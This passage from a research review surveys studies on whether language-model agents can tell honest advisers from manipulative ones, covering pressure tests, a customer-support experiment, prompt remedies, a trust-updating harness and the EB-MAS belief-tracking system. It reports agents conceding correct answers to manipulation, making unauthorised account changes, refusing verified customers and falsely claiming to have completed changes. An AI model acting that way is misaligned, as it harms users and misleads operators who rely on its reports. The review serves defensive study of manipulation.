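The correlation with the rational model was below 0.2 for every model and prompt style, and often close to zero. The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". The correlation rose in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, and significantly in eight. In the best case, GPT-4o went from −0.01 to 0.31, but the rational model still explained only about 10% of the variation in its ratings.

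The rational model also fitted short transcripts better than long ones, which suggests that extra detail distracts the language models from the speaker's motives. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because six of its 24 correlations are zero to at least 14 decimal places. Ratings that vary from video to video would almost never produce such values. Most likely, either the ratings or the predictions were the same for every transcript in each of those groups.

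A low correlation here doesn't necessarily mean that the models were gullible. Every speaker in the sample had a sponsor, so incentives varied less than in the vignettes. A model might have been judging well if it rated a mattress and a dubious supplement differently because of what the transcripts said about them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have used information about competence, which the rational model leaves out. They compared the ratings only with the rational model, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

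### Separating discernment from stubbornness

Consistency with a formula doesn't show whether an agent defers to the right people. To test that, researchers need to challenge the agent with both correct and incorrect objections. If they only count how often it abandons a right answer under pressure, an agent that ignores every challenge gets a perfect score.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested both cases and scored the results with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty. H is the share of correct challenges to which the agent yields, and F is the share of incorrect ones. Two quantities follow from them:

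d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In the theory, the agent has some degree of conviction that the user is right, and yields when that conviction passes a threshold. *Discrimination*, d′, is how much stronger the conviction is on average when the user is right than when the user is wrong, in standard deviations. An agent with a d′ of 0 yields equally often to right and wrong users. *Response bias*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It is negative if the agent yields readily and positive if the agent is reluctant to yield.

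Suppose a developer adds a warning to an agent's instructions, and the agent then abandons correct answers half as often.

| | Yields when the user is wrong (F) | Yields when the user is right (H) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 60% | 80% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| After the warning | 30% | 53% | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The agent has become more stubborn but no better at telling right users from wrong ones, though the developer may be pleased that F has fallen from 60% to 30%.

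Whether the stubbornness helps depends on how often the agent's challengers are right. If nine challenges in ten are correct, the warning lowers the share of conversations that end with the right answer from 76% to 55%. If only one in ten is correct, the warning raises the share from 44% to 68%. A higher d′ would let the developer increase the share in both settings.

### Seven models under the same pressure

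Basta and colleagues asked seven models questions in law, health, business, computer science, other sciences and mathematics. They kept only the questions that a model answered consistently. A simulated user then pushed for a wrong answer where the model had been right and for the correct answer where it had been wrong.

The user never gave an argument, but in different conversations just disagreed, claimed expertise ("I'm a licensed professional in this field"), named a textbook, or repeated the answer up to five times. Claims of expertise had the same wording whether the user was right or wrong, so in this test they had a likelihood ratio of 1 and a vigilant agent would have ignored them. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, but the models could not look them up.

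| Model | Expertise, user wrong | Expertise, user right | d′ | Textbook, user wrong | Textbook, user right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 14% | 67% | 1.50 |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 5% | 55% | 1.72 | 14% | 70% | 1.58 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | 74% | 86% | 0.43 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 66% | 88% | 0.75 | 81% | 91% | 0.44 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 75% | 90% | 0.62 | 78% | 86% | 0.32 |
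| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 92% | 0.48 | 97% | 93% | −0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 99% | unreliable | 96% | 98% | unreliable |

The percentages show how often each model adopted the user's answer. Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. Llama 3.3 70B had been among the most consistent models in the vignettes, but here it adopted almost every user's answer, so the researchers couldn't estimate its d′ reliably. It changed a correct answer only 4% of the time when the user just asked it to double-check, so the pressure must have caused most of the concessions.

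Compared with plain disagreement, naming a textbook made five of the seven models readier to concede. It also made four of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the three Ministral models, worse at distinguishing users who were right from those who were wrong. This is striking because a model that recognised the real textbooks would have had an extra clue about which users were right. A manipulator can invent a reference as easily as a credential.

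Forceful wording made little difference to how often models gave way. Only Ministral 3 14B gave way more as the statements grew stronger, and the GPT-6 models gave way less. When the user escalated over several turns, models were usually most likely to give way at the first challenge. This is partly inevitable, because the cases where models concede most easily drop out after the first turn. The models also faced single challenges of varying strength, which avoid this problem.

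Repetition worked better on the GPT-6 models than any other kind of pressure. They abandoned a correct answer in 21% to 25% of conversations when the user repeated a bare "No, the answer is…" five times. Having five attempts instead of three may partly explain this. The models' d′ stayed at 1.6 or above because they also accepted more of the valid corrections.

After each conversation, the researchers asked the model whether the user's message had changed its answer. When it had, most models usually answered yes, but Ministral 3 8B answered no in 31% of the cases where it had given up a correct answer. Human coders often disagreed about how to classify these explanations, so the exact rates are uncertain, but operators still shouldn't rely on an agent's own account to find out who influenced it.

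The user never says what they stand to gain, so the test measures something narrower than reasoning about interests. The best a model can do is work through the question again and check whether the proposed answer is correct. The GPT-6 models may have done well because they are good at law and chemistry. Each model also received valid corrections only on questions it had consistently got wrong, so the comparison between models is inexact.

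### Giving way in words and in actions

Basta and colleagues also tested the seven models as customer-support agents. Each agent could change the email address on an account only if a system message reported that the customer's verification had succeeded. The simulated customer asked for the change and applied much the same kinds of pressure as before, sometimes with valid verification and sometimes without.

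Five models never made the change without valid verification in 960 conversations each, and they carried out at least 98% of the legitimate requests. One of the five was Llama 3.3 70B, which had given up nearly every correct answer in the other study. If the conversations were independent, 0 failures in 960 would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

The two smallest models failed in different ways. Ministral 3 3B made 58 unauthorised changes in 672 conversations that passed the researchers' checks, and 45 of those changes followed a claim of authority. Ministral 3 8B seldom made an unauthorised change, but it refused half of the customers with valid verification and told another 20% that it had changed the address when it hadn't.

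Models that gave up correct answers when answering questions held to policy as support agents because they had a system message that they could trust and that settled the matter. They didn't need to judge whether the customer was honest. The pressure was also rather unconvincing, because the researchers reused the phrases from the first study. "I'm a board-certified specialist in this exact area" is no reason to change an email address, whereas a real impostor might claim to have lost access to the old account while travelling. The result supports giving agents a reliable record to act on, but it is weak evidence about how they would cope without one.

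### Telling an agent to change its answer only on evidence

The researchers also tested a remedy they call *evidence-gated revision*. They instructed the agent to recheck its answer when a user insists, cites credentials or claims consensus, but to change it only if a specific argument or fact survives the agent's own examination. If the user gives no reasons, the agent should ask for them. They ran three of the seven models with this instruction, with no special instruction, and with a general warning not to simply agree with the user.

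The evidence instruction improved discrimination only for Llama 3.3 70B, and it improved on the general warning only for citations. With the warning, Llama accepted invented textbooks 89% of the time and real ones 94%. With the evidence instruction, it accepted invented textbooks 70% of the time and real ones 97%. The next table shows how the three models responded to claims of expertise. For Llama, the comparison is with the general warning because the model's d′ without any instruction was unreliable.

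| Model and instruction | User wrong | User right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, no special instruction | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna, evidence only | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, general warning | 79% | 97% | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, evidence only | 11% | 38% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B, no special instruction | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 3B, evidence only | 78% | 87% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

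Llama's results follow the same pattern as the invented example. It abandoned far fewer correct answers, but it also rejected most valid corrections, and its d′ barely changed. Ministral 3 3B seemed to get worse, although that result was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The instruction would probably do GPT-6 Luna more harm than good in many jobs. It stops the model from giving in to about 6 of every 100 wrong challenges, but also from accepting about 29 of every 100 correct ones. If both errors are equally harmful, the instruction helps only when fewer than about 17% of challenges are correct. It might help an agent that moves money, because giving in to a wrong challenge does much more harm there, but it wouldn't help a tutor.

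The experiment was a hard test for this kind of instruction because the simulated user never offered a fact or an argument that the agent could examine, and it ignored the agent's questions. An honest user who was asked for reasons could often give some for the agent to evaluate. The result therefore shows that a cautious agent is mostly just stubborn when it has no evidence to evaluate. The experiment did not test how well the instruction would work in a conversation where evidence is available.

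### Whether models suspect malice

A receiver can discount a message for a bad motive only if it thinks of that motive. Xiaoyan Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared the motives that people and models see in the same act. In the scenario, a physician discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for services that nobody provided, and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Two samples of 125 and 742 people had already rated the physician's character and motives. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then did the same as simulated respondents.

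The models ranked the physician's choices much as people did but attributed better motives to him. On a six-point scale, they rated his wish to help others 1.13 points higher than people did, his self-interest 0.91 points lower and his wish to harm the colleague 1.07 points lower. People suspected more hostility when he reported the fraud than when he stayed silent, while the models' hostility ratings changed little or inconsistently. Models can therefore judge someone's behavior much as people do while attributing it to different motives.

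The models might have detected malice but learned in training not to report it. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, looked for this inside Gemma 4 12B, a small open model. They used *linear probes*, simple formulas that detect a particular kind of information in a model's internal activity. They trained each probe on short stories that stated a character's motive outright, then read it just before the model gave its rating. Both measures used a scale where 1 matches stories that state the motive and 0 matches stories that state its opposite.

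When the physician went to the regulator, the probe for intent to harm read 0.16 and the model's rating was 0.01, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers therefore found no hidden suspicion, at least of the kind their probes could detect. However, the model rated the whistleblower's good motives higher than its internal activity indicated. It rated concern for others at 0.75, compared with a probe reading of 0.08, and duty at 1.26, compared with 0.66.

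Gemma's open-ended answers also rarely mentioned malice. In a similar story about an employee at an insurance company, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass colleagues, depending on what the employee did, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

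The pattern also appears in larger, newer models. Four current Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, rated the whistleblower as more helpful, less selfish and less hostile than people did. But a fictional physician has no true motive, so these studies can't show whether people are too suspicious or the models too trusting. They suggest that a model may need a stated reason before it considers malice, and a deceiver with a grudge is unlikely to mention it.

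Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models they tested could accurately judge a malicious adviser's intentions but still trusted the adviser.

### Inferring motives from play

Economic games can also test models, because a player's choices can reveal motives such as greed or aversion to risk. Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, had several recent models predict people's choices in two games. The best models predicted almost as accurately as people in the Social Prediction Game, but their accuracy didn't improve over the rounds. In the Inspection Game, people could recognise a player's motive and apply it in a new context, but these models failed to. This is a serious weakness for a receiver who must predict how an adviser will act if the adviser's bonus changes.

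Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, report better results when the model is a player. In their version of the Inspection Game, the model plays an employee who chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer is a program that adapts to the employee's expectations over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned about as much as people, while GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash earned less. Those three improved when the researchers had them predict the employer's move before each choice, and GPT-4.1 then matched people. In rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to stronger opponents and outperformed people.

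A higher score doesn't prove that a model understood its opponent. With the prediction step, DeepSeek's average score rose from 18.0 to 25.1 although its predictions were no better than chance, and Gemini's score rose although its were worse than chance. Across the groups of players, those who changed their choice more often tended to score higher. The prediction step may have helped some models mainly by making them harder to predict.

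The two studies are compatible because they test different abilities. The employer's payoffs are part of the rules, so a model can anticipate the next inspection without working out what the employer wants. A buyer facing an unfamiliar adviser must first work out the adviser's payoffs.

### Recognising a teacher

Vigilance also includes knowing when a speaker is trying to help. A good teacher picks the example most useful to the learner, so a learner who recognises this can learn more from that example than from one overheard by chance.

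*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) claims to test whether models recognise teaching intent, and reports that a prompt based on a model of teachers' goals improves their judgements. There is reason to doubt the results. The paper describes language-tutoring tasks, but its main table gives 30 correlations for ten existing models that match, to three decimal places, the ones Wu and colleagues obtained with credit cards, houses and medicines. Another 16 figures match those from the YouTube sponsorships. Different tasks wouldn't produce identical numbers, so the paper isn't independent evidence of how well models recognise teaching, which remains unknown.

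### Scoring an agent without the answers

Basta and colleagues could calculate d′ because they had the correct answer to every question and had written every verification result themselves. Wu and colleagues knew each adviser's bonus in the vignettes because they had set it. For real sponsorships, nobody had established how good the products were, so the team could check only whether each model's opinions were consistent with one another.

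The operator of a deployed agent is usually in that second position. The logs may show that the agent gave way to 70% of challenges, but agents with very different d′ values can produce that same rate. If half of the challenges are right, the agent could be the undiscerning one from the earlier example, which yields to 80% of right users and 60% of wrong ones (d′ = 0.59). If three-quarters are right, it could be an excellent agent that yields to 90% of right users and only 10% of wrong ones (d′ = 2.56).

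The operator could slip in some challenges whose answers it knows and calculate d′ from those. This would only show how the agent handles the kinds of manipulation the operator thought of, and real manipulators might try others.

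## Evaluating advice separately from the adviser's argument

In tests by Basta and colleagues, telling models to change an answer only in response to evidence mostly made them stubborn. Another approach is to control what an agent reads when it judges advice. Robinson and colleagues tested a system that asks a model to estimate the value of the recommended action without showing it the adviser's argument.

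### How far an adviser changes what agents do

The October 2026 version of the study tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on three tasks. In web navigation, an agent followed links looking for a safe video game demo among pages the researchers had taken from real scam and virus sites. In online shopping, it chose the best of four listings. In code merging, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program and had to avoid those that would create a security hole.

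An adviser that knew the right answer gave its reasons in one or two sentences. In one code task, the right change stopped a login page from redirecting users to outside sites. The malicious adviser called the main check "a paper shield" and warned that oddly encoded addresses might get past it. An agent would have to study the code to know whether that warning was sound.

| Task | Success with no adviser | With malicious advice | With benevolent advice |
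|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Code merging | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Online shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Average | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered average success by 40.6 percentage points, more than half of the success rate without advice, and benevolent advice raised it by 19.9 points. The paper writes its percentage-point differences with a percent sign. Claude Opus 4.8 solved three-quarters of the web tasks alone and none of them with a malicious adviser.

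The researchers also asked the models to rate the actions the advisers promoted, on a scale from −1 to 1. Bad actions averaged −0.47 and good ones 0.54, and all six models rated the good ones significantly higher. An earlier version of the study, which used box-pushing puzzles called Sokoban, found a similar gap between noticing malicious advice and rejecting it. Models reasoned longer when the advice was malicious, even when they went on to follow it.

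Robinson and colleagues attribute the ratings to naive trust in advisers, but the advisers' arguments could also explain them. A malicious adviser gives false reasons for its recommendation, and those reasons might mislead a model no matter who gave them. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) challenged eight older models with answers from other models. When a model had been right, it switched to the wrong answer 16% of the time if the challenge gave no reasoning and 45% of the time if it gave full reasoning.

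Kim and Khashabi also had the models judge both arguments side by side instead of replying to a user. Seven of the eight models adopted the challenger's answer less often in this setting. On average, they accepted 31% of wrong challenges, down from 45%, but also only 56% of correct ones, down from 66%. These averages correspond to a small rise in d′, from 0.54 to 0.64, so the new setting mainly made the models less likely to accept any challenge, right or wrong. The models could still read the challenger's argument, and Robinson and colleagues go further by removing it.

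### Three queries and a running estimate of trust

A *harness* is software around a model that controls what the model reads and what happens to its answers. At each decision, the *vigilance harness* sends three queries in separate contexts, so that the text of one can't influence the answer to another:

- The model reads the advice and reduces it to one action, such as "choose listing B".
- The model receives that action without the argument and estimates its value, v, from −1 to 1.
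- The model chooses an action of its own, without knowing what the adviser said.

The harness then treats v as evidence about the adviser:

likelihood if the adviser is helpful = (1 + v)/2

likelihood if the adviser is malicious = (1 − v)/2

Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the harness's current trust in the adviser, a number from 0 to 1. The harness doesn't adopt the resulting posterior outright but moves part of the way towards it:

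new trust = trust + α · |v| · (posterior − trust)

The constant α limits the size of each step, and the factor |v| makes the harness learn less from actions the model rates as neutral. The paper writes this trust as λ, but it is closer to the probability that the adviser is helpful than to the weight, also written λ, that a sender puts on the receiver's outcome.

If the adviser recommends the same action the model chose on its own, the agent takes that action. If the two differ, the agent follows the adviser only when its trust in the adviser is greater than τ, an estimate of how often the model succeeds at the task unaided.

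Suppose α is 0.5, as in the experiments, trust starts at 0.5 and τ is 0.7. The adviser recommends something to which the model assigns a value of −0.47, the average for bad advice. The likelihoods are 0.265 and 0.735, so the posterior is 0.265. Trust changes by 0.5 × 0.47 × (0.265 − 0.5) = −0.055, to about 0.44. The next table shows what happens if the adviser instead sends a series of recommendations that each have a value of 0.54, the average for good advice.

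| Good recommendations so far | Trust | Does the adviser prevail over the model's own choice? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | No |
| 1 | 0.57 | No |
| 2 | 0.64 | No |
| 3 | 0.698 | No |
| 4 | 0.75 | Yes |

After a single recommendation with a positive value v, trust is 0.5 + v²/4. This exceeds 0.7 only if v is above about 0.89. The maximum value of 1 raises trust to only 0.75, so a model that succeeds at least 75% of the time by itself will never defer to a first recommendation that it disagrees with.

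### What the harness gains and gives up

Robinson and colleagues compared the harness with a much simpler remedy, a warning in the agent's instructions that the recommendation could be helpful or manipulative. The agent was to follow it only if it believed the recommendation was right.

| Protection | Success with malicious advice | Success with benevolent advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% |
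| Warning prompt | 48.7% | 75.5% |
| Vigilance harness | 66.9% | 73.9% |
| No adviser at all | 71.2% | 71.2% |

Under malicious advice, the harness raised success by 36.4 points and the warning raised it by 18.1. Under benevolent advice, the harness lowered success by 17.2 points and the warning lowered it by 15.6. The biggest difference in protection was in code merging, where the harness raised success by 22.5 points and the warning by less than one. The harness consistently used more tokens, so the researchers suggest that the warning might be enough for expensive models or low-risk jobs.

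The paper attributes the lost benefit of good advice to the models' high success rates, which make the harness unlikely to follow the advice. The formula supports this explanation. Good shopping advice had an average value of 0.645, which raises trust only to 0.60 after one message, no higher than the models' unaided success rates at shopping, which ranged from 60% to 80%. With the harness and a benevolent adviser, agents chose the best listing 72% of the time, only slightly more than the 68% they achieved alone.

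On the averages in the table, an agent that ignored all advice would beat the harness unless more than about 61% of the advice was benevolent. If more than about 68% was benevolent, an agent with no protection would beat the harness. The harness is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between those two figures, and the warning prompt is never the best. The exact boundaries depend on small samples, but an operator needs some idea of how common bad advisers are before choosing a defence.

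A lower τ seems to make better use of the ratings. The researchers also ran the harness with τ fixed at 0.5, which lets a first recommendation prevail whenever its value is positive. Averaged over shopping and code merging, this version succeeded 57% of the time with malicious advice and 97% with benevolent advice, compared with 31% and 95% for unprotected agents. These two tasks suggest that evaluating advice separately can improve discernment as well as resistance, but this setting was chosen after the results were known, so new tasks would be needed to confirm it.

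Web navigation is the exception, with agents at a τ of 0.5 succeeding only 46% of the time with malicious advice and 33% with benevolent advice. Poor valuations can't fully explain the 33%, because an agent that rejected every recommendation should still have matched the 79% success rate it had without advice. The harness may have extracted the wrong link from some messages, or agents may have run out of moves by switching between the adviser's route and their own. The paper notes that web navigation is unusual but doesn't explain why.

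### Where the design is weak

The test had only 4 web tasks, 10 shopping tasks and 10 code tasks. Web navigation still counts for a third of each average, and a single web task is worth 25 points of a model's web score. The harness significantly outperformed the warning overall, but its gains for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 weren't significant on their own. The setting may also have affected how seriously the models took the danger. Grok 4.5 refused to continue one web task because it led to pirated software, then complied once the researchers said it was a game.

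The harness doesn't protect an agent that can't judge the value of the recommended action. In Sokoban, where the models rated bad moves less accurately than bad actions in the other tasks, the warning prompt gave better protection than the harness. An agent can also fail to recognise good advice. In web navigation, the models gave good links an average value of 0.05, and a recommendation with that value raises trust by less than 0.001. An agent that knows little about the subject benefits most from advice but is also least able to tell that the advice is good.

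The harness doesn't represent what the adviser stands to gain. If a buyer learns that the adviser earns a commission on listing B, the calculation stays the same unless someone changes the starting trust by hand. The harness also can't add extra trust when an adviser recommends a listing that pays it nothing. It infers intentions entirely from whether the advice looks good, so an honest mistake lowers trust as much as a lie. This hardly matters for a single purchase, since the buyer should reject the advice either way. It does matter once the commission ends, because only a biased expert's advice would then improve.

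An adviser that earns trust before exploiting it can also get the agent to follow bad recommendations. In the worked example, five recommendations with a value of 0.54 raise trust to 0.79. A sixth with a value of −0.47 lowers trust to 0.74, which is still above τ, so the agent follows the recommendation. After ten good recommendations, the agent would follow five in a row that the model valued at −0.47, because the final choice depends on trust in the adviser and not directly on the value of the action. (An action valued at −1 would always fail in this example because it would halve the trust.) The harness doesn't have the model value its own choice, so it can't compare the two actions and take the better one.

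### Checking the argument instead of hiding it

The harness discards facts as well as rhetoric. If an adviser writes that the seller has admitted to a cracked hinge, the valuation query receives only "don't choose B" or the name of another listing. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), a study of how models look for security flaws in code, discusses this trade-off. A contributor's description may explain a change's purpose and assumptions, so removing it could make the review worse, but these descriptions also carry some of the strongest attempts to influence the reviewer. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, hiding them when a model judges whether the code is secure and restoring them when it checks whether the code does what the contributor intended.

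In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested a way to check a message without discarding its content. They gave models pairs of functions from real programs, one with a security flaw and one with it repaired, along with notes from an automatic code analyser. Some notes were true, and others were false claims that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing.

False assurances lowered the models' detection of real flaws by up to 19 points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. A false alarm often led a model to look for the check and find it, whereas a false assurance gave it no such reason to look. This pattern appeared across models from four vendors and suggests that a deceiver will usually do better by reassuring an agent than by alarming it.

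Changing the instructions didn't reliably help. The best wording raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions, but the gain disappeared on a new set. The researchers then had a model check each note against the code in a separate query and showed the auditing model which notes had failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised accuracy by 12 points when the notes gave false assurances and didn't reduce it when the notes were true. A second model gained about half as much, which wasn't statistically significant.

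These results also support separate checking when the advice comes as a tool's notes rather than an adviser's persuasive prose. They don't show that the method preserves the benefit of good advice, because true notes had raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which left little benefit to lose. The models could also check every note against the full code, whereas a laptop buyer who reads that the battery is new has nothing comparable to consult.

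### Recording why a belief changed

Both methods examine advice before the agent acts, but neither records how a claim came to influence the agent. Li and colleagues propose such a record for groups of agents, where one agent's unsupported claim can enter another's memory and later look like an established fact. Their system, EB-MAS, stores each important belief with its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source and a score for how open it is to manipulation.

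A new message can only propose a change to a belief. The language model extracts the claim, the evidence offered and the size of the proposed change. Other software checks where the evidence came from, using records such as sender identities and digital signatures. If five messages trace back to one origin, the system treats them as dependent on the same evidence. It then limits how far the belief may move:

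largest change = η · Q · (1 − u) · (1 − r)

Here Q is the overall quality of the verified evidence, u is the uncertainty of the belief, r measures signs of pressure in the message, such as urgency or appeals to authority, and η is a scaling constant. Suppose η is 1, u is 0.2 and accepting a message in full would raise the strength of the belief that B is the best laptop from 0.25 to 0.75. For a signed test report with Q = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the limit on the change would be 0.58, so the system would allow the full increase of 0.5. For an urgent sales message with Q = 0.3 and r = 0.6, the limit would be 0.10, so the belief would rise only to 0.35. The system can also hold a change until someone verifies it, or reject it.

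EB-MAS keeps a history of these changes, so it can detect when many small ones have moved a belief further than the evidence justifies. The vigilance harness stores only its current level of trust, not the reasons for it. But the harness directly evaluates whether an action is good, while EB-MAS could accept a harmful recommendation from a source with impeccable credentials. EB-MAS also doesn't calculate what a sender would gain. It checks for pressure in the wording and coordination between sources, so a liar who writes calmly and acts alone can evade it.

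The evidence for EB-MAS is preliminary. Li and colleagues first ran simulations in which they assumed how beliefs would respond to manipulation, so the results mostly illustrate the idea. They also built a prototype and tested it on 400 attacks designed to make GPT-4o mini, an older model, select a malicious tool. The model selected the malicious tool in 6.5% of the attacks without protection and in none with EB-MAS. A plain list of trusted tools also stopped every attack, and neither defence blocked any legitimate tools.

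Another test used 1,013 requests designed to elicit deceptive answers about images and text. An automatic judge rated 68% of a model's direct answers as unsafe, and 8% were unsafe and still got past EB-MAS. In the larger of two checks on harmless cases, the system wrongly blocked 2.5%. A second automatic judge agreed with the first on only 82% of the cases compared. This test also measures how well the system filters a model's answers, which is a different task from deciding what an agent should believe.

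The most relevant test followed GPT-4o mini through four rounds of messages. Some messages repeated a claim from a single origin or gradually changed its meaning. The table shows how often each defence let an unsafe change into the agent's stored beliefs.

| Defence | Unsafe changes accepted, of 240 attacks | Legitimate changes blocked, of 219 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| List of verified origins | 24 | 0 |
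| Trained classifier of origins | 20 | 10 |
| EB-MAS without its checks on shared origins and accumulated change | 74 | 0 |
| Full EB-MAS | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row suggests that those two checks are responsible for the result, but the researchers removed both together, so they can't tell how much each contributes. They also designed the attacks around the weaknesses that the checks address. A perfect score therefore shows that the checks work as intended, but it is weaker evidence that the system would resist attackers who choose their own methods. One obvious method is to forge records of origin, since the system relies on them to decide which evidence to count. Li and colleagues leave that test for later work.
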